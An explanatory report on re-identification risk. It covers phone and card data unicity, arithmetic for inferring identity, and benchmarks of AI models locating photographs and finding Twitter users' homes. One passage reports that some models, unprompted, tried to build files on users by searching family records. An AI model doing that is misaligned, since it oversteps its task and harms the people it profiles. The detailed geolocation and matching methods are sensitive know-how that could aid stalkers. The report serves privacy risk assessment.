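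In an article for the International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), El Emam assumed that the 1.1 million cardholders were a 5 per cent sample from a country with 22 million, and simulated that country. He concluded that less than 1 per cent of the population was likely to be unique on four purchases, even though 90 per cent of the sample was.

The result depends on the design of the simulated country, in which everyone was either unique or had exactly one double. A 5 per cent sample that includes one member of a pair has a 95 per cent chance of missing the other. In a country made up entirely of pairs, about 95 per cent of the sample would therefore look unique although nobody was. This proves that sample figures can mislead badly, but it doesn't show that real populations are made up of such pairs.

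In 2021, Farzanehfar and colleagues, including de Montjoye, replied by measuring unicity in random groups of increasing size drawn from 1 million phone users. Three points singled out 98 per cent of people in a group of 100,000 and 93 per cent in the full dataset. In the full dataset, two points singled out 69 per cent and four points 98 per cent.

They also tried El Emam's method on the same data. With two points, unicity was 86 per cent among 200,000 people. The method predicted that it would drop to 30 per cent among 1 million people, but the measured figure was about 70 per cent. They proved that the method always gives the lowest estimate consistent with the sample.

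A simulation extended the unicity estimates to populations larger than the dataset. Each simulated person was assigned ten neighbouring antennas and a number of records, with times and places drawn to match patterns in the real data. The results closely matched the measured decline in unicity for populations of up to 1 million. For 60 million people, about the population of a large European country, the simulation estimated that four points would single out 93 per cent of people.

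The exact percentage is less reliable than the general result. The simulation estimated that four points would single out about 99 per cent of people in a dataset of 20 million, slightly more than the 98 per cent measured at 1 million, even though adding people to a dataset cannot make the others easier to single out. The estimates also depend on assumptions about how active people are and how they spread their time between places. Farzanehfar and colleagues varied these assumptions in 63 versions of the simulation. At 20 million people, four-point unicity averaged 88 per cent across the versions, and the lowest was 43 per cent.

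### The lower bound

Farzanehfar and colleagues also wanted a figure that did not depend on the simulation, so they used the shape of the decline. Take one person and a set of points from her trace, and let q be the probability that another person, chosen at random, also fits those points. In a dataset of N people whose movements are independent of one another, the probability that nobody else fits is

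(1 − q)^(N − 1)

Each new person multiplies this probability by the same factor, 1 − q, so each lowers it by slightly less than the one before. If q is one in a million, the first million people reduce her chance of being unique from 100 to about 37 per cent, and the next million reduce it from 37 to about 14. A curve that falls like this, quickly at first and then more slowly, is *convex*. Unicity is also convex because it is the average of many such curves, one for each person and set of points.

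Farzanehfar and colleagues measured how quickly unicity was falling between 900,000 and 1 million people, then extended a straight line with that slope to larger populations. The unicity curve is convex, meaning its decline slows as the population grows, so true unicity should lie on or above this line. With four points, the line reaches 73 per cent at 20 million people and 22 per cent at 60 million. With five points, it is still 87 per cent at 60 million. Even 22 per cent is more than four times the 5 per cent re-identification risk that a United Nations data centre accepts.

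El Emam's method also amounts to drawing a straight line, but a steeper one, from a dataset of one person, where unicity must be 100 per cent, through the figure for the sample. The method assumes that unicity keeps falling at the average rate between those two points, which includes the steep early decline. In the credit card data, unicity fell by 10 percentage points in the sample. At that rate, it would fall by 200 points in a population 20 times as large, so the line reaches zero long before 22 million people.

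The proof assumes that every trace comes from the same underlying distribution, so a larger dataset contains more people of the same kind in the same places. The bound therefore applies to a fuller sample of one country, but not to a dataset that adds a country where people live differently. The proof also assumes that people move independently of one another. Shared patterns such as commuting and weekends are consistent with this assumption, because the common distribution can include them, but a couple who travel everywhere together violate it. Farzanehfar and colleagues assume that such ties have a negligible effect in large datasets. This seems reasonable for four random points, since even couples spend many hours apart.

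The 22 per cent bound is also guaranteed only if the measured slope is right. Going by the published figures, unicity fell by about 0.13 percentage points between 900,000 and 1 million people, and extending the line to 60 million people repeats that drop 590 times. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the measured drop would therefore move the bound by about 6 percentage points.

Pyrgelis and colleagues had already tested a country-sized dataset from a mobile operator with more than 30 million users, and found that three or four points from a single day were enough to single out one trace. This refutes the general claim that a crowd of that size hides everyone in it. But their records were much richer than the call records in the other studies, averaging 279 events per person per day, because the network also logs a phone when it moves between areas or requests data. The result therefore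 doesn't show whether so few points would be enough in sparse call records from 30 million people.

El Emam was right that the risk should be measured in the population rather than in a convenient sample. His estimate of 1 per cent was a worst case for the researchers he criticised, and later measurements from phone data make so low a figure very unlikely for location records. His estimate for purchases has been tested less thoroughly, because nobody in this dispute repeated the test on a country's full set of credit card records.

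| Study | People | Period | Each point gives | Two points | Three points | Four points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De Montjoye and colleagues, 2013 | 1.5 million | 15 months | Hour and antenna | – | – | 95% |
| De Montjoye and colleagues, 2015 | 1.1 million | 3 months | Day and shop | – | – | 90% |
| Yin and colleagues | 4.57 million | 34 days | Time of call and antenna | – | – | about 75% |
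| Farzanehfar and colleagues | 1 million | 3 months | Hour and antenna | 69% | 93% | 98% |
| Mishra and colleagues | 100,000 | 75 days | Time slot and grid cell | about 97% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

### Unique is not the same as identified

None of the percentages in the table is a share of people identified by name. El Emam also makes this objection, and it is stronger than his estimate of 1 per cent. The credit card study showed that most records were unique. It called this re-identification, and journalists repeated the word, but the study did not name any cardholder.

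To attach a name to a record, someone needs both the dataset and auxiliary information that links a name to some of that person's movements. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (Fiore, Katsikouli and colleagues, 2019) lists ways to get the auxiliary information, such as following the person, collecting social media posts that carry a location, or obtaining leaked records. A stranger who has worked out four places the nurse visited, but has no phone records to search, knows only those four places, and an operator's analyst who has the records but knows nothing about her can't tell which are hers.

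Getting access to the dataset is often harder than singling out a person in it. El Emam argues that organisations usually share such data under contracts and security controls, which make an attack less likely. That is true of much research data, but the phone records that exposed the American church official in 2021 were for sale.

The outside facts may also be hard to get. In INFORMS's *Let's be reasonable about data privacy* (2015), Luk Arbuckle, a data scientist who had worked at the company in which El Emam had an interest, doubts that anyone would know the place and date of four of another person's card purchases. He says he barely remembers his own from the previous week. His doubt applies less to people who post pictures and remarks about their days, because a model may be able to infer places from these.

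But an attacker does not learn random points from a trace. Fiore and colleagues note that most studies take the attacker's knowledge from the dataset itself, so every known point matches a record exactly. They call this the attacker's best case and think it unlikely in practice. A photograph might show that the nurse was in a park one Saturday afternoon, but if she made no call there, the dataset has no record of it. A search that requires a match on every point would then rule out her trace. Locations inferred from photographs are also imprecise, which can place her under the wrong antenna.

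Tests that use random points can overstate or understate how many people could be singled out with real knowledge. Where someone lives and works are the easiest locations to learn. Among frequent callers in Shenzhen, the two most visited places singled out only 17 per cent, far fewer than four random points did across all subscribers. In the smaller, finer-grained Japanese dataset, home and workplace singled out about 68 per cent, and adding one more regular place raised this to 91 per cent. Sensitive places alone, such as clinics and places of worship, singled out fewer people. Among the Japanese users who had visited such places, the two sensitive places they visited most singled out about 9 per cent, and the top three singled out more than half.

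Pyrgelis and colleagues found that an unpopular location narrows the search more than a busy one, and that locations recorded during working hours reveal more than those from other times. People who travel a lot are also easier to single out. One picture from a remote hiking hut could therefore narrow the search as much as several from the nurse's local station.

Unicity tests also start with someone known to be in the dataset. An attacker usually can't be sure of that, because the target may use another network. Pyrgelis and colleagues avoided matching their records to real anonymous posts partly for this reason. If a post's author isn't one of the operator's customers, the search may still return a single trace, which will belong to someone else.

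Studies that match two real datasets come closer to an actual attack, but they are rare and hard to check. *Towards matching user mobility traces in large-scale datasets* (Kondor and colleagues, 2017) compared phone records from 2.8 million people in Singapore with public transport records from 3.3 million. The researchers had no list showing which phone belonged to which passenger, so they could only estimate how many matches would be right.

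An attacker can also learn something private about a person whose trace is not unique. In an invented example from Fiore and colleagues, two records in a dataset match what an attacker knows about a man called Charlie. Both list an income of €74,000, so the attacker learns Charlie's income without knowing which record is his.

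## Working out how many people an inference could mean and how often it is right

Someone trying to identify a stranger usually has a few inferences, such as a neighbourhood, an approximate age and an occupation, rather than a phone company's records. Simple arithmetic gives a first estimate of how many people fit those inferences, how often a claim about them will be right, and how fast the danger grows as models improve. Each calculation depends on assumptions that don't hold in real populations, and the resulting error is sometimes a factor of several hundred.

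### Counting the people who fit

If a model places the nurse's home within 1 km of a point on the map, the home is in a circle of π × 1², or 3.14 km². About 31,400 people live in that circle in a city district with 10,000 residents per km², and 157 in farmland with 50 per km². Each further inference narrows the group. Her sex narrows it to one in two, her year of birth to one in 80 if people's ages are spread evenly over 80 years, and her occupation to one in 500 if nurses are that common.

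| Inference | Share who fit | People left, city | People left, countryside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home within 1 km | – | 31,400 | 157 |
| Sex | 1 in 2 | 15,700 | 79 |
| Year of birth | 1 in 80 | 196 | 1 |
| Occupation | 1 in 500 | 0.4 | 0.002 |

We already know that the nurse herself fits, so the 0.4 is roughly how many other residents we should expect to fit as well. If n people live in the area and each has a probability p of fitting, the chance that nobody else fits is (1 − p)^(n − 1), as with phone traces. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019), in *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, also give a formula for the chance that a match is right:

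(1 − (1 − p)^n) / (np)

This second chance is higher because an attacker who finds several people who fit can still pick the right one by luck. If two other people fit, he has one chance in three. In the city example, p is 1 in 80,000 and n is 31,400, so there is a 68 per cent chance that the nurse is the only person who fits and an 83 per cent chance that a match is right.

The radius matters because area grows with its square. If the model can only place her within 5 km, about ten other people in the city also fit the same inferences. In the countryside, a circle needs a radius of 14 km to hold as many people as the 1 km circle in the city. A capability threshold of "within 1 km" therefore covers very different degrees of exposure, depending on where the person lives.

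The table's figures also hold only if every inference is correct. If the place, sex, birth year and occupation are each right 80 per cent of the time, and the errors are independent, all four are right only 41 per cent of the time. In the other 59 per cent, the attacker has ruled out the woman he is looking for. He can reduce this risk by making coarser claims. A five-year age band is more likely to include her than a single birth year, but it raises the expected number of other people who match from 0.4 to 2.

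### The same sum in bits

Privacy researchers often do this calculation in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidates. An attribute shared by a fraction f of people supplies log₂(1/f) bits. Sex supplies 1 bit, birth year 6.3 and occupation 9.0, for a total of 16.3. Singling out one of 31,400 people takes log₂ 31,400, or 14.9 bits. The three attributes supply 1.4 bits more than needed, and 2^(−1.4) is the 0.4 in the table.

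Bits make it easy to compare different kinds of information. Doubling the radius of the circle quadruples the number of people in it, so the attacker loses two bits, and learning the person's sex recovers only one. A rare attribute can provide more bits than several common ones. *Using game theory to thwart multistage privacy intrusions when sharing data* estimated that 157,681 people shared the geneticist Craig Venter's year of birth, sex and state of residence. A search of a people-finding site that also included his surname returned two records. The surname provided roughly 16 bits, about as many as all three attributes together in the nurse's case.

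### Attributes that go together

Multiplying fractions, or adding bits, is valid only if the attributes are independent, which they sometimes nearly are. *Demystifying the likelihood of reidentification in neuroimaging data* reports that the Pittsburgh area has 865,000 people aged 20 to 49. About 423,000 of them are women, and 70,000 of those women are aged 25 to 29. Multiplying 865,000 by a half for sex, and then by a sixth for one of the six five-year age bands, gives about 72,000, which is close to the reported 70,000.

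The nurse's attributes are much less independent. Suppose the circle surrounds her hospital, so one resident in 50 is a nurse rather than one in 500. Suppose also that nine nurses in ten are women and that nurses' ages are spread over 45 working years instead of 80. The circle then contains about 628 nurses, 565 of them women, and about 13 of those women were born in any one year, compared with 0.4 in the first calculation. Once the attacker knows her occupation, learning her sex adds only 0.15 bits of information instead of 1.

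Age and place are also related. Sweeney (2000), in *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely*, describes a ZIP code (a US postcode) at the State University of New York at Stony Brook where 4,666 of the 5,418 residents were aged 19 to 24. Dividing the population evenly over 80 birth years would predict 68 people per year, but those six years averaged nearly 800 each. Sweeney concludes that nobody can generally predict how rare a combination is from how rare its parts are. Finding out requires counting the combinations in the population.

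Home and work locations give the most extreme example. Golle and Partridge, in *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs*, used US Census Bureau data on where 103 million workers lived and worked in 2004. The bureau had replaced the real records with synthetic ones designed to preserve the pattern of commuting. An average census tract, an area with about as many residents as a ZIP code, was home to 1,592 workers and the workplace of 1,954. If people chose the two places independently, the expected number of workers with any particular pair of average tracts would be

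1,592 × 1,954 / 103,289,243 ≈ 0.03

Almost everyone would then be unique, but the median worker actually shared a pair of tracts with 20 others. Part of the gap exists because many people work in tracts with far more jobs than average. But even the tract with the most jobs, 166,680 in Los Angeles County, would draw fewer than three workers from an average home tract. Most of the gap must therefore come from people working near home, which gives many neighbours the same pair of tracts.

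Correlation made the median candidate set hundreds of times larger than multiplication predicts, but the set was still small. About a quarter of workers were in a set of five or fewer. Golle and Partridge equate knowing a tract with knowing a location to within a kilometre or so. With census blocks, which are often single city blocks, the median worker was unique. With counties, the median set was 34,980 people. People who crossed a boundary to get to work were much easier to single out than those who lived and worked in the same area, and 94 per cent of workers crossed a tract boundary.

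### Birth dates, postcodes and 15 attributes

The best-known figure in this field is Sweeney's estimate that ZIP code, sex and full date of birth were likely to identify 87 per cent of the US population uniquely in 1990. A count of the bits of information in these attributes seems to support the estimate. Cook's *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate* puts the total at 29.7 bits, and the US population is between 2^28 and 2^29, so 29.7 bits should be enough to identify everyone.

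Sweeney's method, however, gives an upper limit. She compared the number of people in each age group in a ZIP code with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex. For ages 19 to 24 there are 365 × 2 × 6, or 4,380, combinations. If the ZIP code had no more than 4,380 residents of that age, she counted all of them as unique. But some of those residents would probably share a combination by chance. If exactly 4,380 people had random birth dates and sexes, only about 37 per cent would have a combination that no one else had. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's project, now describes the estimate as "at most 87 percent".

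Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, allowed for shared birthdays by assuming that births fall at random through the year. If n people of the same sex and birth year live in a ZIP code, the probability that no one else in the group shares a given person's birthday is (364/365)^(n − 1). AboutMyInfo's page compares a Massachusetts ZIP code that has four men aged 20 with one that has 1,523. By Golle's formula, each man would have about a 99 per cent chance of being unique in the first ZIP code but only a 1.5 per cent chance in the second.

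Golle put the national figure at 61 per cent for 1990 and 63 per cent for 2000. He could not explain why Sweeney's figure was 87 per cent, because he lacked details of her method, but her counting rule probably accounts for much of the difference.

Neither figure is much use for judging a model that reads someone's posts, because it is far more likely to work out an approximate age than a birthday. Golle found that ZIP code, sex and year of birth, without the day or month, singled out 0.2 per cent of people. The median person under 50 shared all three attributes with about 200 people, and 90 per cent of that age group shared them with at least 40. A model that infers a suburb, a sex and an age within a year or two is therefore still far from identifying most people, and needs a rarer detail, such as an unusual job.

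To study the effect of having more attributes, Rocher and colleagues fitted a statistical model of how common each attribute value is and how attributes vary together. They tested it on 210 populations built from census and survey data, and its estimates of the share of unique people were off by about two percentage points on average. They then estimated that 15 demographic attributes would make 99.98 per cent of people in Massachusetts unique.

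They also applied their model to a 1997 case in which Sweeney used a voter list to find the hospital record of William Weld, a former governor of Massachusetts, from his ZIP code, sex and date of birth. The model gave a 58 per cent probability that Weld was the only person with those details, and a 77 per cent chance that Sweeney's match was right. If the record had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8 per cent.

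The 99.98 per cent figure is a model's estimate, and nobody checked it against each resident. It also assumes that the attacker has 15 exact values. If the attacker inferred those values independently, with 90 per cent reliability each, all 15 would be right only 21 per cent of the time. The result is strong evidence that a detailed and accurate profile singles out almost everyone, but it provides little evidence about a profile full of guesses.

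Even a unique and accurate profile identifies someone only if it can be matched to a list of names. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) describes an experiment by Sweeney's team on volunteers who had shared their DNA with the Personal Genome Project. About 579 had given their ZIP code, sex and date of birth. Using voter rolls and other public records, the team named 241 of them, or 42 per cent. The project confirmed that 97 per cent of those names were right, counting nicknames as correct.

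### Rare attributes and false alarms

Candidate-set arithmetic starts with one person and counts the others who fit. Someone searching a forum for everyone with a certain attribute has a different problem, which is that most members don't have it. Suppose 1 per cent of a forum's 10,000 members belong to a persecuted religion, and a model flags 90 per cent of them (its *sensitivity*) and correctly clears 90 per cent of everyone else (its *specificity*).

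Of the 100 believers, the model flags 90. Of the other 9,900 members, it wrongly flags 990. Its list has 1,080 names, and 90 of them are right, so its precision is about 8 per cent. In general, for a base rate b,

precision = (sensitivity × b) / (sensitivity × b + (1 − specificity) × (1 − b))

Better sensitivity hardly improves precision. A model that identified all 100 believers would still have a precision of only 9 per cent, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of non-believers. To reach 90 per cent precision while identifying 90 believers, the model could wrongly flag only ten of the 9,900 non-believers, which requires a specificity of about 99.9 per cent.

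The table keeps sensitivity at 90 per cent and gives the precision for different base rates.

| Base rate | Specificity 90% | Specificity 99% | Specificity 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 50% | 91% | 99% |
| 1% | 8% | 48% | 90% |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 8% | 47% |

Testers often build a test set in which half the people have the attribute, so that they have enough positive cases. The first row describes such a test. The last row describes a forum where one member in a thousand has the attribute. When the same model infers that a member of that forum has the attribute, it is right about a hundred times less often than in the test.

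The list can still cause harm despite its low precision. The people on it are eight times as likely as the average member to be believers, which may be enough for a state that tolerates errors to use it.

An attacker can also raise precision by testing the flagged people again. After the first test, the odds that a flagged person is a believer are 1 to 11. A second test with the same error rates multiplies those odds by nine, which raises precision to 45 per cent, and a third raises it to 88 per cent. These gains depend on the tests making independent errors. A model asked the same question about the same posts three times will mostly repeat its first mistake. Testing with new evidence, such as posts from another site, comes much closer to independence.

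The formula also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the population changes, which may not be true. A model tested on atheists and devout believers could have much lower specificity on a forum for people who study religion, where nearly everyone mentions prayer.

### When an obvious guess does as well

Common attributes cause the opposite error, because an attack can score very well by always giving the most common answer. Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of an attack that predicts construction workers' sex with 98 per cent accuracy by answering "male" every time.

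A fair comparison therefore needs the best guess someone could make without the evidence being tested. Francis and Wagner cite a 2014 study of a statistical model that predicted doses of the drug warfarin. An attack that used the model to infer facts about patients appeared to beat guessing by 22 per cent, but the guesses were based only on how common each answer was in the population. The advantage fell to 3 per cent when the attack was compared instead with its results on patients whose data had not been used to train the model.

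A dispute over the 2010 US census was about the same point. In 2019 John Abowd of the Census Bureau reported that an attacker could use published tables to reconstruct the records of 46 per cent of the population and re-identify 17 per cent. Other researchers found that assigning attributes at random from national statistics reconstructed records about as well. Francis then showed that guessing the majority race or ethnicity of each census block had higher precision and recall than the bureau's attack.

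The U.S. Census Bureau revised its analysis to focus on people who differ from the majority in their block, for whom the obvious guess is wrong. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* reports that an attacker could correctly infer the race and ethnicity of 3.4 million such people, about 1 per cent of the population. That figure is far smaller than the original claim, but harder to dismiss. Someone testing a language model could likewise score it separately on people for whom the obvious guess is wrong, such as male nurses.

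An average can also hide a high risk to a few people. Francis and Wagner note that a well-known attack on Netflix ratings identified only 2 of 50 targets with very high confidence. An average over all 50 might make the data look safe, although it was unsafe for those two. When they scored attacks on moderately anonymised data, more than a quarter of the attacks counted as safe under an earlier measure but risky under one that takes recall into account.

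### When the person may not be on the list

Base rates apply to names as well. An attacker who matches forum accounts against a staff directory doesn't know which account holders work there. Lermen and colleagues give a formula for this case. Let π be the share of accounts whose owner is on the list. For accounts with an owner on the list, let T be the share that the system names correctly and M the share that it names wrongly. For accounts with no owner on the list, let F be the share to which it gives a name anyway. Then

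precision = πT / (πT + πM + (1 − π)F)

Suppose T is 40 per cent and M and F are both 2 per cent. If every owner is on the list, precision is 95 per cent. With the same system, precision falls to 67 per cent if one in ten owners is on the list, and to 17 per cent if one in a hundred is.

Lermen and colleagues estimated that their system would still have at least 9 per cent recall at 90 per cent precision if only one account in 10,000 had a match. To achieve that, it could give a false name to only about one in a million accounts without a match. They tested only 5,000 such accounts, so the estimate must rest on a cut-off at which the system named none of them. The estimate may be right, but the test was too small to establish it, because finding no errors in 5,000 accounts is compatible with a true error rate as high as 6 in 10,000. At that rate, precision would be about 1.5 per cent.

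A longer list also contains more people who resemble the target by chance. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, fitted a two-parameter formula to 476 sets of results. One parameter represents the average information in bits, and the other represents how unevenly people are spread among groups of lookalikes. In their example, a method that identifies 99 per cent of people in a group of 100, and 80 per cent in a group of 1,000, would identify only about 21 per cent in a group of 10,000. The formula forecast results for groups ten times larger with a typical error of about five percentage points, and did much better than rules of thumb based on bits alone.

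Some methods lose accuracy more slowly. *Expanding the attack surface* found that the accuracy of its attack on location and grocery data fell only slowly as the dataset grew. A tester therefore needs results at two or more list sizes before drawing any conclusion about a whole city.

### Twenty photographs

A person who posts one photograph gives a model one chance to locate her, and a person who posts 20 gives it 20 chances. Four known places and times can be enough to single out most people in a phone dataset, so a useful question is how often a model will get at least four of the 20 right. If it places each dated photograph correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the answer is one minus the chance of getting zero, one, two or three right:

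P(at least 4) = 1 − Σ C(20, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(20 − k), for k = 0 to 3

C(20, k) is the number of ways to choose k photographs from 20. At p = 0.10 the four terms are 0.122, 0.270, 0.285 and 0.190. They add up to 0.867, which leaves a 13 per cent chance that the model places at least four photographs correctly. At p = 0.25 that chance is 77 per cent. Making the model two and a half times as likely to place each photograph therefore exposes almost six times as many people.

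The rise is steepest in relative terms when the model is still poor. Raising the score per photograph from 0.05 to 0.10, a gain of only five percentage points, multiplies the exposure by about eight. Among a million people with 20 such photographs each, the number with at least four correctly placed would rise from about 16,000 to 133,000, and at 0.25 it would be 775,000. More photographs have a similar effect, so an attacker may not need to wait for a better model. At p = 0.10, doubling the number of photographs to 40 raises the chance of placing at least four correctly from 13 to 58 per cent.

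The second column of the table gives these results. The other two change one assumption each.

| Average chance per photograph | All photographs independent | Half the people never locatable | Five places, four photographs of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.6% | 7% | 0.003% |
| 0.10 | 13% | 29% | 0.05% |
| 0.15 | 35% | 45% | 0.2% |
| 0.20 | 59% | 49% | 0.7% |
| 0.25 | 77% | 50% | 1.6% |
| 0.30 | 89% | 50% | 3% |

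The third column assumes that half of people photograph only plain interiors, which the model can never place, and that the other half have twice the average chance of being placed. A weak model then exposes more people than the simple calculation predicts, because its successes are concentrated among the same people, while a strong model exposes fewer. The number of people exposed starts rising at a lower average score and rises more gradually. A developer who waits for the average score to look dangerous could already have exposed many people whose photographs are easy to place.

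The last column gives the chance that a model finds at least four different places when someone photographs the same few places repeatedly. The calculation assumes five places with four photographs of each, and a model that recognises a place in either all four or none. The chance is tiny throughout. Four photographs of one balcony give four different times, but times distinguish people much less than places do. Yin and colleagues found that, among frequent callers in Shenzhen, knowing only a person's most visited place left a median of 943 candidates. Knowing the top two left 38, and knowing the top three left one. Real photo collections probably fall between the second and last columns, since most people also take some pictures away from their usual places.

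Clustering protects people from a search of a location dataset, but not from someone who wants to know where they live, such as a stalker. That person needs to recognise only the home, and in the same example the chance of recognising any one particular place is p.

The attacker also has to work out which answers are wrong. At p = 0.25, a model that places all 20 photographs will typically get five right and 15 wrong. There are 4,845 ways to pick four of the 20 answers, and only five of those sets contain no mistake. Without other evidence, the attacker can't tell which five. Clustering may help, because correct answers for photographs of the same suburb will agree, but a model can also make the same mistake repeatedly.

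Someone with a location dataset can search it for people whose traces fit at least four of the model's 20 answers. If each answer fits one person in 2,000 by chance, and the answers are unrelated, a search of 1 million traces would turn up about 0.0003 people by coincidence, so the wrong answers would barely protect the person being sought. If the model favours busy places, and each answer fits one person in 100, the search would turn up around 40 people by coincidence. The protection therefore depends on where the wrong answers fall, which an average location error does not measure.

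Most attackers have no such dataset, and those who do will find gaps in it. Suppose the nurse's phone recorded her location in three in ten of the hours when she took a photograph. The chance that a photograph gives a usable match falls from 0.25 to 0.075, and the chance of at least four matches falls from 77 per cent to about 6 per cent. A dataset that logs a phone every few minutes would reverse most of that fall, so the danger from the same model depends heavily on what location data an attacker can buy.

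## Testing how closely models locate photographs and people

How much 20 photographs expose someone depends on how likely a model is to locate each one correctly. Researchers measure this by testing models on photographs with known locations. Results vary widely. GPT-4.1 placed 61 per cent of one set of photographs within 1 km of the right spot, but only 11.6 per cent of another set within 100 km. A score is therefore of little use to decision-makers unless they know which photographs the testers chose, what help the model had and how the testers counted its answers.

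### How a location test is built

Testers get photographs from Flickr, where many users attached coordinates, from street-view services, or by taking their own. They delete the metadata, which can include GPS coordinates, but the picture itself can also contain the answer. In *GeoContext*, Zhang and Wang (2026) found nine street photographs on which a vehicle's camera had printed the coordinates. Their AI checker flagged six, and their human reviewer excluded eight.

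Famous landmarks are another problem, since recognising the Eiffel Tower takes much less skill than finding someone's street. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Not Where You Think*, ran a test on 525 ordinary outdoor photographs. They used software to discard pictures that resembled "a photo of a landmark", then removed any other famous or clearly identifiable places by hand, which lowers a model's score. Anthropic removed close-ups and other images that nobody could locate, which raises the score. Most people's photo collections contain both kinds of picture, so neither score is an estimate of how many of one person's pictures a model could place.

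Testers also decide whether the model may search the web, look for copies of the picture online, or turn the camera to see more of the street. The model then guesses the location, and the testers measure how far that guess is from the true location.

### Three ways to score the answers

The most useful score for judging private harm is the share of photographs that a model places within a given radius r:

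share within r = (photographs with a location error of r or less) / (all photographs)

Researchers use the terms accuracy, recall and leakage for the share of photographs that a model places within a distance r of where they were taken. If refusals count as misses, this share is recall at a resolution of r. Many papers label 1 km "street level" and 25 km "city level", but *AI Knows Where You Are* (2025) uses 20 km for a city, so the distance is a safer guide than the label. "Street level" also overstates the precision, because many people can live within 1 km of a point in a dense city.

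The median location error is the middle value when the errors are sorted by size. A few very large errors barely affect it but can dominate the mean. In Shi and colleagues' test, Gemini-3-Flash had a median error of 9 km and a mean error of 521 km. But the median also doesn't show how accurate the best guesses are, which are the ones a stalker can use.

The third score comes from GeoGuessr, an online game in which players work out the location of a Street View scene. For a location error of d kilometres,

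score = 5000 × exp(−d / 1492.7)

An answer 200 m from the nurse's home scores 4,999.3 out of 5,000, and an answer 10 km away scores 4,966.6. The gap is less than 33 points, even though the first answer identifies her street and the second is in another town. A model would gain about as much by improving a useless guess from 1,019 km away to 1,000 km away.

Average game scores also hide this difference. Gemini-3-Flash placed about 50 per cent more of Shi and colleagues' photographs within 1 km than GPT-5-mini did (25.7 per cent against 17.0 per cent), but its average game score was only 13 per cent higher. A capability threshold based on the game score would mostly test whether a model identifies the right country.

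### Anthropic's 6,000 photographs

In September 2026 Anthropic published a test on 6,000 Flickr photographs from every continent. The models had no tools, so they had to rely on the images and their training. Anthropic compared them with humans using published results from 458 GeoGuessr matches.

| Model or group of players | Median location error | Share within 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
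| Claude Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| GeoGuessr Champion Division (top 0.01%) | 151 km | – |
| GeoGuessr Master Division | 174 km | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 385 km | 16.7% |
| GeoGuessr Gold Division | 1,714 km | – |

Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 have almost the same median error, but Kimi K3 placed 1.7 times as many photographs within 1 km. It placed nearly as many within that distance as Opus 5, whose median error was less than half of Kimi K3's. Ranking the models by median error would therefore underestimate Kimi K3, the only model in the table whose weights have been released publicly and can't be recalled.

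Anthropic attributes the Mythos models' lead to better vision and more knowledge of the world. In one example, Mythos 5 correctly placed a pub called the Stag's Head in Cape Town. A better-known pub of the same name in New Zealand misled the two weaker Claude models, one of which answered Wellington and the other Melbourne.

Anthropic concludes that the best models are approaching superhuman skill at locating outdoor photographs. The human comparison is weak support for this because the players saw different pictures and may have had a harder task. They could turn and move within each Street View scene, which helped them. But these scenes are often stretches of road with little to identify them, and in other tests models did much worse on them than on Flickr photographs.

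### A week of posts from 1,697 people

Anthropic's second test asked models to find the homes of 1,697 Twitter users from one week of each user's tweets, taken from GeoText, a public collection from 2010. "Home" meant the centre of the small cluster of points from which the user sent the most messages, so some of these homes may be offices or colleges. The models could search the web, but a monitor blocked any search that contained a user's pseudonym or copied a run of words from a post. Anthropic's *GeoText User Geolocation* counts a refusal or failed answer as a miss at every distance.

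| Model | Median location error |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 20.1 km |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 20.9 km |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21.7 km |
| Kimi K3 (open weights) | 26.4 km |
| GLM 5.2 (open weights) | 31.0 km |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31.3 km |
| Always guessing New York City | 727 km |

For 135 users, or 8 per cent, at least one of the six models reliably gave a location within 1 km of home. Of these users, 95 had mentioned a specific place, such as a hall of residence, a named venue or a street. Another 17 had revealed their location less directly, through slang, local television, transit lines or sports teams. Anthropic attributes the other 23 mostly to lucky guesses, in which the model named the centre of a city and the user happened to live nearby. Without those 23, the share falls to 6.6 per cent. That figure still combines the successes of six models, and an attacker who ran all six would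 have to choose between their answers.

The text test had a smaller median error than the photograph test, but far fewer of its answers fell within 1 km. A week of ordinary posts often revealed the metropolitan area but seldom the neighbourhood, whereas a photograph tended to reveal either the exact place or very little. The two tests aren't strictly comparable, because the Twitter users were much more geographically concentrated than the photographs.

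The models were probably not recalling the collection. When Anthropic gave them only the pseudonyms of 185 users, their median errors were between 800 and 2,000 km, worse than the 677 km from always guessing New York. Anthropic suspects that its restrictions on searching limited the models' accuracy, and that a user who let them build up a file on each person over several turns would locate people more precisely. Some models tried to build such files unprompted. One user had posted a memorial that included a grandmother's surname, and both Mythos models searched for the surname or for family records. They found the family's metropolitan area, but their guesses were about 90 km from the user's home.

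### Ordinary photographs, and a defence that edits them

In an October 2026 paper, Shi and colleagues used 525 photographs that are closer to what people post, including 150 residential scenes and 95 centred on people. Their system, GeoTrace, has a model list the visible clues, then narrow the location from country to street using web searches.

| Share placed within | Gemini-3-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
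|---|---|---|
| 1 km | 25.7% | 17.0% |
| 25 km | 58.5% | 48.4% |
| 200 km | 78.9% | 66.9% |
| 2,500 km | 94.9% | 87.1% |

Shi and colleagues report that Gemini cost $0.173 per image, although their total of $95.38 for 525 images works out to about $0.18. At that price, each photograph placed within 1 km cost about 71 cents. Both models are small, cheap versions, so an attacker wouldn't need a developer's best model.

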